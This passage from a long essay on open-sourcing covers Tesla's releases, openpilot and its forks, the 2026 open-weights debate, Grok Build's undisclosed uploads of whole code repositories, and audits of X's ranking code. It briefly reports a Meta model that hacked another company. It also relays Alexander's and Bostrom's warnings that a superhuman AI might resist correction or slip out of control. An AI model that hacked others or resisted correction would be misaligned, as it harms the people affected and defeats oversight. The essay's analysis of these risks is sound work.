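Electrek's *Musk says Tesla to 'open source' Model S and X* later listed what Tesla had released. On GitHub there were eight files, excluding two housekeeping ones. Five describe the messages that parts of the car send one another over its internal network, and Tesla had posted those almost a year before the announcement. The other three are a disc image of diagnostic software and two short guides. Tesla's service site also has five document packages behind a login, covering three electronic units, the diagnostic software and some design documents.

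The release leaves out most of the car's design. Tesla did not publish its computer-aided design files, mechanical drawings or parts list, nor the designs of the motor, the battery pack and the electronics that drive the motor. It released the software only in compiled form, and it gave the material no open-source licence. The GitHub page of Tesla's *2008-2012 Roadster Development and Diagnostic Software files* refers readers to terms that consist of a one-paragraph disclaimer of liability and grant nobody the right to copy, change or pass on the material.

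*Is Tesla open source?* (Gingerich, 2023), a review for the Software Freedom Conservancy, reports that the files Tesla released when it announced an open source car broke an open source licence. They contained several copies of the Linux kernel without source code or an offer to supply it. Gingerich wrote to Tesla and had received no answer three weeks later.

The files have still been useful. Independent garages use them to keep old Roadsters running, and Antmicro's *Virtually recreating the Tesla Roadster with open source tools* (2024) describes how engineers used the released software to simulate the car's electronics. Electrek gave Tesla some credit because few carmakers publish even this much. Hackaday called Renault a better example because the open version of its small electric car, the Twizy, came with enough information for others to build on.

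### The plan for the Model S and Model X

In July 2026, a few months after Tesla stopped making the Model S and Model X, Musk said the company would open their designs and software as it had the Roadster's. On 27 July, 钟 (2026) reported in *特斯拉开源Model S/X全设计资料*, on the Chinese technology site IT168, that Tesla had given no date, list of files or licence terms. According to 财经网科技's *马斯克开放ModelS和X设计资料与软件* (2026), a Tesla executive repeated the announcement on 4 August and told owners, repair shops and enthusiasts that they would be able to study how the cars work. By early December there were no reports that Tesla had released any files.

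This release could matter far more than the Roadster's, because Tesla built these cars in large numbers for over a decade. Electrek says a real release would include the design files, the source code and an open licence, as well as the Linux code that Tesla has owed since 2013. It expects something closer to a repair manual. Tesla's record so far makes that more likely, and a repair manual would not let anyone check the software that steers the car.

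### openpilot, which really is open

Unlike Tesla, comma.ai publishes driving software that outsiders can read, change and run. Its driver-assistance system, openpilot, which owners add to ordinary cars, steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. The company's founder, the hacker George Hotz, first planned to sell a plug-in device for selected car models. CleanTechnica's *Comma.ai Adds Driver Monitoring To Its Self-Driving Software Stack* (2018) recounts that the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sent him a warning. comma.ai has since described the code as research software, not a product, and told users that they are responsible for obeying local law.

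In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai gives three principles: the driver must always be paying attention, must always be able to take back control at once, and must have time to react to any change in the car's path. A camera monitors the driver's attention, and a separate check detects whether their hands are on the wheel.

The last principle depends on limits in the software. A trained model does the driving, and nobody can read it line by line. A separate program in readable code restricts what the model can make the car do. Even if the model output a command for the hardest turn that this program allows, the car would take about 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. Pressing the brake stops openpilot from controlling the speed. comma.ai tests every change to the code automatically, and keeps ten of its devices in a closet replaying recorded drives.

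Since the code is open, anyone can publish a modified version, known as a fork. comma.ai asks the developers of forks not to weaken the driver monitoring or the limits on steering and braking. If they change the safety code, they must drop the openpilot name, and their version must still pass all the safety tests. comma.ai bans forks that break these rules, and their users, from its servers.

Some developers cooperate. The team behind sunnypilot, a popular fork, publishes its own list of forbidden changes, *Prohibited Safety Modifications*, and also threatens to ban violators from its channels. Others do not. comma.ai put a fork named Apilot on its list of unsafe ones, probably because of changes to the driver monitoring. Apilot's README warns that comma.ai will ban any device that uploads data while running it, and that users are responsible for accidents. People could still download Apilot.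 A ban cuts users off from comma.ai's online services, but the software in the car keeps working.

Openpilot shows that a company can publish driving software with serious safety limits but cannot make everyone keep them. The evidence here does not show how safe openpilot is on the road. There seem to be no public figures comparing its crash rate with those of carmakers' own systems, and a fair comparison would have to separate the official version from the forks, whose users may never report anything.

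### How far the comparison with AI holds

The software that Musk promised at DEF CON was meant to keep intruders out of cars. Its closest equivalents in AI are the filters around a hosted model and the systems that guard weights against theft. He did not offer to publish Autopilot. His argument about cars therefore supports sharing safeguards much more directly than sharing a frontier model, for which openpilot is the better precedent.

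Misusing car software usually requires a compatible car. Someone who switches off openpilot's driver monitoring can endanger only people near the car and is sitting in it at the time, so even a reckless person has some reason to be careful. A person who fine-tunes an open-weight model to help with fraud or hacking needs only a rented computer, and the victims may live on another continent.

Regulators also have more control over cars than over AI models. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and can face recalls, while in the European Union an authority must approve a model before it goes on sale. But Gingerich complains that NHTSA had no right to read Tesla's code even when faulty software led the company to recall ten years' worth of cars. He wants owners to be free to modify the software, provided that someone certifies the result before it goes on the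 road, just as an inspector checks a home-built car. That could work for cars because they have to use public roads, where the police can stop them. A modified AI model can run in private, and an inspector might never learn that it exists.

Tesla's experience differs most from an open-weight release in patching. Tesla could repair Mothership overnight because it ran the only copy, and it can send new software to cars already on the road. The developer of a closed AI model has the same advantage, but the publisher of an open-weight model, like comma.ai, cannot make anyone give up an old version. That matters less with cars, because most drivers want a fix for a fault that might kill them.

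Public inspection of car software is attractive because much of the code is readable. A reviewer can find the steering limit in openpilot and check that it works. The driving model is as opaque as the weights of a language model, but its opacity matters less because it acts only through a few physical controls. A developer can also put limits around an AI agent, for instance with a harness that blocks file deletion. But no number separates harmful text from harmless text the way a steering limit separates a sharp turn from a gentle one, and anyone with the weights can run them without the harness.

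The last difference is how far harm can spread. A bad openpilot fork endangers traffic around the cars that run it. A single fault can reach a whole fleet only if the cars share a point of control, such as Mothership, which was what worried Musk. A closed AI service also has one, so an intruder or a dishonest employee at the host could affect every user. Open weights remove that shared point because no central server controls the copies. But one person with a copy can run it on many machines and use them all against strangers, which nobody can do with a single modified car.

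## The arguments for publishing and for withholding

In July 2026, some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, according to press reports. Much of the American AI industry responded with a joint statement in defence of open weights. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to sign it and published a reply. Together, the two texts contain many of the arguments made about publishing frontier AI since Musk and Altman founded OpenAI.

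### The July 2026 statement

On 22 July Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and 20 other organisations published the statement *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 2 August the number of companies had reached 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Amazon and SpaceX appear in the longer list of signatories that Microsoft posted in August. Musk did not sign in his own name, but The National (2026) quotes his post on X giving the statement his "full support".

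The signatories ask the US government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They neither promise to publish any model themselves nor call on developers to release training code. A company can therefore sign while keeping all its best models closed, as several signatories do.

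OpenAI's position is unclear. Three or four days before the company signed, a spokesperson told Axios that the progress of Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework for testing new models quickly and managing their risks. At the time, OpenAI had not explained how open models would fit into that framework.

### The case for publishing

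People who want developers to publish the weights of frontier models rely on some or all of these premises:

1. Many inspectors find flaws that a developer's own staff miss.
2. Outsiders can study a model properly only if they have it.
3. It is dangerous for one company or government to control the most capable AI.
4. Users and countries should not have to depend on a few firms.
5. Competition lowers prices.

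Supporters of publishing conclude that developers should normally publish capable models and governments should restrict a release only in response to demonstrated harms.

To support the claim about inspectors, the signatories point to open source software, which runs most of the internet and which outsiders have tested for decades. They add that keeping a model closed does not make it safe, since thieves can steal it, customers can misuse it, and it can go wrong in ways that nobody outside the company can detect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), gives a reason outsiders might help with safety in particular. A developer gets frequent, objective feedback about how capable its system is, because the system either does the task or fails. It gets much less feedback about how safe the system is, so wishful thinking can last longer,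 and outsiders who do not share the developer's hopes can help correct it.

Researchers can do some of this work by sending text to a hosted model and reading its answers, but the host decides what they may send and can change or retire the model mid-study. With the weights, they can also look inside the model and repeat the same experiment years later. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

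The signatories similarly argue that if attackers are using advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to find the security holes in their own systems first. A hospital could run a downloaded model on its own machines to search its software for holes without showing that software to another company. Nvidia also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, with SpaceXAI among the founding members, to promote open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", as Axios reported.

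Musk and Altman started from the premise about concentrated control in 2015. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a new version of it in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe, and wrote that trusting an absolute power to be benevolent has not led to good outcomes in the past. This version of the argument does not assume that AI is harmless. A model powerful enough to be dangerous in public hands also gives a great deal of power to whoever keeps it private, so each increase in capability strengthens the case against a single owner.

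A more ordinary worry is that a business can lose products it has built on a hosted model if the host raises its prices, withdraws the model or stops serving the business's country. A business with a saved copy of the weights can keep using the model. The signatories present this as a benefit to American customers and to "American sovereignty", but the reasoning applies equally to a government in Europe or Africa, which could run an American or a Chinese model on its own computers without either country's permission.

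Open weights lower prices because anyone with enough chips can host them. Several companies can sell access to the same model and compete until the price is close to the cost of running it, whereas a closed model's owner decides who may sell access. The signatories expect organisations to use cheap, specialised open models for routine work and pay for frontier models only when a task needs one. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face has long made a similar argument. According to Fortune (2025), he backed a letter in February 2025 that called for public datasets and for incentives to develop smaller open models that suit people's needs and use less energy. Someone could accept this case for many modest open models and still oppose releasing the most capable ones.

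### Meta's change of position

Meta was for some years the best-known American publisher of open-weight models. It released its first Llama model in February 2023, and in July 2024 Zuckerberg published an essay that made nearly all of the arguments above. He wrote that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, that they would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and that large institutions with good AI could hold small bad actors in check. He also said that Meta could afford to give models away because its business did not depend on selling access to them, and that years of building apps under Apple's rules had taught him not to depend on a competitor's platform.

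A year later, Zuckerberg was more guarded. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026, Meta's new Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg said open models would follow.

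On 10 August 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) explains that Meta made them by distillation from the larger, closed Muse Spark. Meta also promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model, and Zuckerberg published his essay the same day. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) adds that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check that each release met them. Chan and Ortutay's *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026) reports that a Meta model had hacked another company only days before these announcements.

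On 2 September Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 as a hosted service. *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.3* (van Weelie, 2026) reported the next day that open weights were still to come. Version 1.3 had therefore replaced version 1.2 as Meta's best model before the public could download 1.2. Grok 2.5 was likewise no longer xAI's best model when xAI released its weights.

Meta's stated principles have changed much less than its releases. Nolan suggests that Meta returned to openness because its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it wanted to regain momentum, reassure investors and win political support. These commercial reasons explain the timing fairly well. Safety may explain some of Meta's caution in 2025, but the company has not said what it learned in the following year that made it safe to promise to release the weights of a stronger model.

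### The case for withholding

The opposing argument has fewer premises, and they depend on one another more closely:

1. A developer cannot undo a release.
2. Safeguards do not bind anyone who has the weights.
3. Published methods speed up every developer, including careless ones.
4. Attackers may gain from a new capability sooner than defenders do.

These premises imply that a developer should not publish a model that could do very serious harm, or the methods for building one, until there is good evidence that the release is safe.

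Because a release cannot be undone, a wrong decision to publish can do far more harm than a wrong decision to wait. A developer that keeps a harmless model private for six months only delays the benefits by six months. Even a developer that thinks its model is probably safe therefore has some reason to wait. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some models likely to appear soon might be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first, and looked for other ways to get the benefits people want from open source.

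Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, took a similar view in 2024. He wrote that open models were perhaps helping safety more than they harmed it at the time, since academics could study them and the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. He thought this would change as models improved, and that democratic governments, not company executives, should decide which models could be released openly.

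Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the current version of the case in his reply to the July statement. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He worries about models that could help with cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that have serious faults of their own. If such a model is open, its developer can hardly apply safeguards, monitor its use or take it back. He argued that banning American companies from using these models would not help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be planning such attacks. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

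Amodei rejects the signatories' belief that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and gives biology as his example. A capable enough model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a virus that could cause a pandemic. Defenders would have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people, which takes years in the best case. An AI model could shorten the research, but people would still have to run the trials and produce the doses. Defenders are at less of a disadvantage in computer security because they can use the same model to find a flaw and write the fix, though every owner of the software must then install it.

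Anthropic disagrees with the signatories but shares their fear of concentrated power. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it to gain military superiority or repress its own people. He thinks it makes little difference whether such a government publishes its models, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for its army and security services. He proposes keeping advanced chips out of China and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models on an industrial scale.

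### Alexander's reply to Musk and Altman

The premise that publication helps careless developers comes from an older argument about loss of control. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, made that argument in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), six days after Musk and Altman announced OpenAI. Musk and his co-founders received the essay by email.

Alexander opened with a parable in which some people in the 1920s fear that a single country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts and post the instructions to every household. But a bomb built slightly wrong will destroy half the world, and within a week the whole world has been destroyed.

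In the interview that launched OpenAI, the journalist Steven Levy asked whether open AI would empower a "Dr. Evil". Alexander thought that both the question and the founders' answer took for granted that somebody would control a superintelligence. He would be relieved if anyone could control the first one, even a villain. He proposed a different scenario, a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as it takes to be sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has an advantage because skipping the tests saves time. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr. Good's team and build a lead large enough to leave time for testing. He argued that if Dr. Good publishes each discovery, that lead disappears, and the most careless person with a supercomputer determines how fast everyone moves.

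He accepted that openness made sense if AI improved gradually and was easy to control. There would then be many AI systems of similar strength, and it would matter who owned them. But he thought that a hard takeoff, a jump to superhuman ability within weeks, was a serious possibility. Evolution took millions of years to get from cow-like mammals to hominids with spears, but hominids got from spears to nuclear weapons in only tens of thousands of years. Once engineers have the basic principles, adding more simulated neurons might be enough to reach superhuman ability. After a hard takeoff, there would be no period in which everyone had an AI and the AIs kept one another in check. He also doubted that people could correct a superhuman system's faults as Google corrects a bad route in its maps, since the system might resist.

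Alexander argued that if one company came to dominate a slowly improving technology, competitors and governments could deal with it, as they had with Microsoft. The company could overpower the government only if its AI became stronger than the US military before anyone could react. That would be a hard takeoff, so OpenAI's plan to share AI would come too late. On this view, openness would do little to prevent the worst abuses of power it was meant to guard against, though it could help prevent milder ones.

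Alexander's dilemma depends on his confidence that a government will notice a dangerous company in time and act in the public interest. He did not discuss what happens if the government itself has the AI, which worries both Zuckerberg and Amodei. His takeoff scenario also looks less likely now in one respect, because AI has improved over years, not weeks, and many companies have had systems of similar strength. That could change if AI takes over most AI research. In July 2026 people at frontier AI companies, including Amodei and Sutskever, signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The letter had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison.

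The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects, and pointed out that the first human-level AI would need substantial computing resources. The cost of training frontier models now makes his point about computing a good reply to fears about published code, but a poor one when the developer publishes the weights, because Dr. Amoral can then skip the training.

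The careful developer may also behave less safely once it has more rivals. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that OpenAI had made DeepMind more dangerous by becoming a credible competitor to it, and that publishing OpenAI's results would create further competitors who might care less about safety than either company.

### Bostrom's different verdicts on different kinds of openness

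Most of the arguments so far treat openness as a single choice. In *Clopen AI* (2016), the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and noted that people who worked on AI safety disagreed about this. Bostrom's paper is the most thorough attempt from that period to answer the question.

Bostrom expected openness to be good in the short term. Software and ideas can be copied at almost no cost, so sharing them lets more people benefit. He was less certain about the medium term, because companies may invest less in research if competitors can use the results for free. For the long term, he considered two problems. The control problem is how to make advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people who control such AI use it for the common good.

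In his view, openness makes the control problem harder mainly by making the race closer. Suppose that making a system safe takes six months of extra work after everything else is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one whose competitors have the same code and are a few weeks behind would lose the race by doing it. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

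He was also sceptical of Altman's idea that many AI systems would restrain a bad one. If developers all start from the same published code, their systems may share a fault and fail together. Even a variety of AIs might not protect people. Bostrom draws an analogy with modern humans, whose competition with one another did little to protect the other human-like species that once lived alongside them.

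On the political problem, he granted Musk's main point that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise AI. But he described how openness could have the opposite effect if computing power is plentiful and only one last insight is missing, because publishing everything else gives any small group a chance to supply that insight and win. He also thought that having many independent holders of advanced AI would make it harder for the world to coordinate. If it ever became cheap to engineer a destructive organism and very expensive to defend against one, having more holders would make it more likely that somebody would release one.

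The table gives his conclusions for each thing that a developer might share.

| What the developer shares | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific findings, algorithms and source code | Useful techniques spread; monopoly becomes less likely | A closer race, in which nobody can afford to pause | Good while advanced AI is far off; probably harmful near the end |
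| Safety techniques and analyses of risk | Every developer can use them and outsiders can improve them | They may reveal other technical details | Good, if little else leaks out |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Competitors may speed up | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | Trust grows and outsiders can supervise | None that he stresses | Generally good |

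He mentions openness about data but does not assess it separately. His reasoning suggests that he would judge it as he judges openness about source code, because he says that competitors who shared their algorithms would still differ mainly in their data and computing power.

Bostrom did not treat weights as a separate category. Publishing them does more than publishing source code to close the gap between developers, which is the effect he feared most. It also helps outside safety researchers more than a paper or a program would, and he valued that benefit among others. His paper does not settle whether the harm or the benefit is larger.

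Bostrom's view on publishing science and code depends on timing. Early findings will probably have spread by the time advanced AI arrives, so publishing them does little harm, and a developer could publish at first and stop later. Sutskever described a similar plan to Musk in 2016. But Bostrom saw a flaw in this approach, because openness reassures people about monopoly only if the developer cannot withdraw it, and a laboratory that can stop publishing later has not committed to sharing advanced AI.

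Whether to publish also depends on whose welfare counts. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if advanced AI could greatly extend lives, people alive now have a strong interest in getting it soon. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding a catastrophe, and has less reason to accept a closer race to build advanced AI in return for getting it sooner.

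### Who profits from each position

Bostrom notes that a company can profit from giving software away if it sells something people need in order to use the software. That describes many of the July signatories. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Hugging Face runs the site where people download the weights. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backs start-ups that want good models for free. Free models would bring all of them business even if the safety arguments in the statement were wrong. TechCentral.ie points out that flexible American rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic.

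Companies that sell closed models have the opposite interest, because a free model nearly as good as theirs limits what they can charge. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, in which large companies support safety rules that keep smaller competitors out. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this had never been his goal. The measures he does support, on chips and distillation, would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. His call for mandatory tests is harder to attribute to self-interest, because Anthropic's own models would have to pass them, although a rich company can afford the tests more easily than a poor one.

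The statement required nothing of OpenAI and Google, which signed it although, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), their business still depends on closed models, as Anthropic's does. Anthropic refused to sign, which left it to defend that business alone. The statement also required nothing of SpaceX, which had no current Grok model with public weights. The signatories defend distillation as a widely used and legitimate technique, although the Grok 2.5 licence bans it.

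Commercial motives are a reason to distrust what a company says about its own products. They are less useful for judging the arguments about publishing and withholding, because people with no model to sell, such as Alexander, Bostrom and Venkatasubramanian, have made arguments on both sides.

### Three premises in dispute

The signatories and Amodei agree about a good deal. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei accepts that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. Neither side wants to ban open-weight models as a class. They disagree about models capable enough to be dangerous, and evidence could in principle settle much of that disagreement. It turns on three premises:

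- **Outside scrutiny makes published systems safer.** The signatories infer this from the history of open source software. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop.
- **Open release adds little to misuse, or helps defenders at least as much as attackers.** The signatories rely on this for computer security, and Amodei doubts it most for biology.
- **Openness makes loss of control less likely.** Musk and Altman expected many AI systems to keep one another in check. Alexander and Bostrom expected a closer race, in which careful developers could no longer afford to wait.

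## Does outside scrutiny make published systems safer?

The claim that publication makes software safer assumes that someone outside the company reads the code, notices a fault and reports it, that the company repairs it, and that users install the repair. In July 2026 outsiders examined Grok Build, the coding assistant from Musk's AI company, both before and after the company published its source code. Comparing the two examinations gives a fairly good idea of what access to the source contributed.

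### How outsiders caught Grok Build

Grok Build is an agent harness that programmers run on their own computers. It reads and edits their files and sends text to a Grok model on SpaceXAI's servers. Any such tool has to send some code, because the model can only work on files it receives. But the company had marketed Grok Build as not transmitting code, according to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud*.

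To check, a researcher who goes by the name cereblab routed the program's internet traffic through a proxy that decrypts and records every request (cereblab, 2026, *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*). The researcher also planted files with unique markers, which would be easy to recognise in the recordings.

Grok Build was sending data through two channels. One carried to the model the files that Grok Build had read, including a file of fake passwords with nothing blanked out. The other copied the programmer's whole repository, meaning the project's files and a record of past changes, to the company's storage on Google's cloud. In a test on a 12 GB repository of random data, the model received 192 KB. The storage channel had carried 5.10 GiB, about 27,800 times as much, and was still uploading when cereblab stopped recording.

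In another test, cereblab told the tool to reply "OK" and open no files. The tool uploaded the repository anyway, and cereblab used the captured data to rebuild the project, including a planted file that the model had never opened. The upload also included the history of changes, which can still contain passwords that a programmer has deleted from the current files. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the upload, because the setting controlled only training.

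Other people repeated the work. One commenter found 339 queued uploads in the logs on a second machine, including a session that covered the user's entire home directory. The security firm Cantina took the compiled program apart and found that the upload still ran with all the agent's tools switched off (*Every agent will have a grok build moment*). After better tests, cereblab withdrew an early draft's conclusion that the large uploads failed, and the commenter withdrew an incorrect claim that some privacy settings did nothing.

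The uploads stopped on 13 July. The Hacker News (2026) reports that cereblab ran the same version six more times and recorded none. The company had changed a setting on its servers that turned off uploads in every copy of the program. It could have reversed that setting just as quietly, and a later version, 0.2.99, still contained the upload code.

So outsiders found the fault, proved it and got it switched off while Grok Build was closed. They could do this because the program ran on machines they controlled and had to send its data over connections they could watch.

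### What the source added

Musk promised the same day that all the uploaded data would be "completely and utterly deleted". Gergely's *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* recounts that Sam Altman then needled Musk in public. OpenAI's coding harness, Codex, was already open source, so readers of its code could have spotted a hidden upload. A few hours later, Musk committed to publishing Grok Build's code, which came out on 15 July. SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026) called publication the most direct way to build a reliable harness and did not mention the uploads.

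Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, counted 844,530 lines of code, leaving out comments and blank lines. He found that the code for sending files to Google's cloud was still there, but that one of the main upload functions now did nothing except return a fixed error. That is better protection than a server setting. To revive that function, the company would have to change the program and ship a new version, and if it kept publishing the source, readers could notice. (An InfoQ article carried by Huxiu's *马斯克连夜开源Grok Build，但84万行代码里还留着上传用户整个代码库的痕迹* (2026) warns that the company could in theory restart uploads without an update. That fits version 0.2.99 better than the function Willison read.)

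Publication also let outsiders trace ordinary bugs, which they could not have done from network traffic. The engineer Elliot Arledge found that the project's automated tests did not compile, with more than 190 errors. After he repaired them, 24,663 tests passed and 28 failed. He traced all 28 failures to existing bugs that the broken build had hidden, some of them in tests that read the user's real settings for a rival tool.

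It is less clear that such discoveries reach users. Schmalbach (2026), in *Grok Build Is Open Source, but xAI Won't Take Your Patches*, points out that xAI develops Grok Build internally, occasionally copies the code to the public site and accepts no outside fixes. Someone who fixes a bug may share a modified version, but everyone else has to wait for xAI to make a similar change. xAI has at least started paying outsiders who report security flaws.

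Reading the source code could not resolve the main worries of people whose own code was already on the company's servers. Willison noted that the company had published everything as a single change with no earlier history, so readers could not trace when the upload code was added or who wanted it. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) lists other unknowns, including how many users the uploads affected, how long the company kept the data, and how customers could verify that it was gone. About two hours after the company announced the deletion, Cantina found that the company's storage system still recognised some of the uploaded files. Cantina could not retrieve any contents, and a system can list a file for a while after erasing it, so this does not prove that the deletion failed.

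A conflict about consent also remains unresolved. The company said it had respected the choice of users who disabled uploads, and Cantina says its observations fit that, but cereblab recorded a full upload with "Improve the model" switched off. The two accounts may refer to different settings, because a separate privacy command controls what the company keeps. Cantina wrote that publishing code "settles debates that statements can't", but this release settled only what one version of the program does on a user's machine. A programmer who compiles that version and connects it to their own model no longer has to trust the company's servers, which is probably the largest safety gain from the release.

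### What X's code revealed and hid

Outsiders can watch Grok Build's traffic, but X runs its recommendation system entirely on its own servers, so readers of the published code have to take the company's word that X uses that code.

Outsiders have still learned a good deal. Within days of Twitter's first release in 2023, readers found that the company gathered statistics on groups of users labelled Democrat, Republican, "power user" and "Elon" (Fortune, 2023). NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics found that key parameters and the trained model's weights were missing. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Twitter also withheld most of the code for training the systems that detect rule-breaking posts, because it feared that people would use the code to evade them. That fear is reasonable, but some of those systems quietly reduce a post's reach, so users have good reason to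 want to inspect them.

The most thorough reading is by Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. They studied the 2025 version of the older repository, about 615,000 lines, with help from Anthropic's Claude models. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back until they reached an explanation or the published code ran out, which it did at 13 points.

X's 2023 code boosted posts from accounts that pay for a blue checkmark, multiplying their scores by four for people who followed the account and by two for people who did not. By 2025 those multipliers were gone or no longer ran. But X still gives its ranking model the author's checkmark status, and the release does not include that model. Readers of the code can therefore tell that paying may affect reach, but not by how much or in which direction.

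The ranking formula has a similar gap. The model predicts how likely a viewer is to take actions such as liking a post or replying to it, and the system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. These 30 weights are settings that engineers choose, unlike the billions of weights inside a language model. All of them are zero in the published code because X sets the real values elsewhere. The system can also use Grok to label posts as spam or low quality, but the release does not define either term.

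Grok also labels posts by political leaning. According to a programmer's comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this. But the system can log how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts it shows each user, and outsiders cannot see what X does with those logs.

Partial code can also mislead a careful reader. X had left parts of the 2023 system in the repository, containing 36 references to settings that no longer exist there. Bekavac and Mayer would have reported these as gaps in the live system if they had not checked whether the current program used that code.

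X rewrote the system and published the new version in January 2026. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun called the code "redacted" and said it gave only a pretence of transparency. X had withheld the ranking weights "for security reasons". In August it published them, along with more of its filters, and said that outsiders could run the ranker themselves, according to a TechCrunch report carried by Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), which used the 2023 code to reconstruct how X ranked posts, notes that the weight on replies had fallen from 13.5 to 5.0. This figure shows how much X rewards replies, and researchers could put it straight into their simulation.

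Knowing that a filter exists does not always show whether a company has used it properly. On 16 August X switched on a filter named Brazil2026ElectionFilter, which keeps posts by election candidates out of the recommended feeds of people who do not follow them (The Brazilian Report, 2026). Brazilian election rules require a similar restriction. Later that month the country's electoral court gave X 24 hours to explain why its algorithm had excluded more than 1,500 candidates' accounts, according to OECD's *Brazilian Electoral Court Demands X Explain Algorithmic Bias in Candidate Recommendations* (2026). The court also wanted X to preserve its data and submit to a judicial audit, which can examine records that are not in any published program.

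### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

Open source software has always had more code than people were willing to read. An AI model can now read a large program in hours and look for security holes, so finding them is now often easier than dealing with them.

PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, had an emergency of this kind in October 2026. Researchers auditing its public code with OpenAI and Google models found and reported two critical flaws, and the project shipped fixes on 21 October, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word had leaked early. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, amid fears that attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately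 vulnerable decoy servers, SC Media UK reported, but there was no news of mass attacks. The defenders seem to have won, though some had to restrict their own sites.

PHP got its fixes quickly because the whole industry was watching, but most projects get less attention. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software, and the security firm VulnCheck reviewed it critically in November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, which means about 4% were fixed. The true share may be somewhat higher, as a ledger can lag behind the repairs, but the backlog is clearly large. Someone has to confirm each report, write a fix that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install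 it, and many open source projects rely on a few volunteers for all of this.

VulnCheck also tracks flaws across the whole software industry. By mid-November it had recorded more than 100,000 for 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and attributed most of the rise to AI, Clubic reported. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. That is only partly reassuring, because the same share of twice as many flaws means about twice as many exploited ones, roughly 1,400 so far, and attackers have had little time to use the flaws that became known in the autumn.

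### Attackers, defenders and closed code

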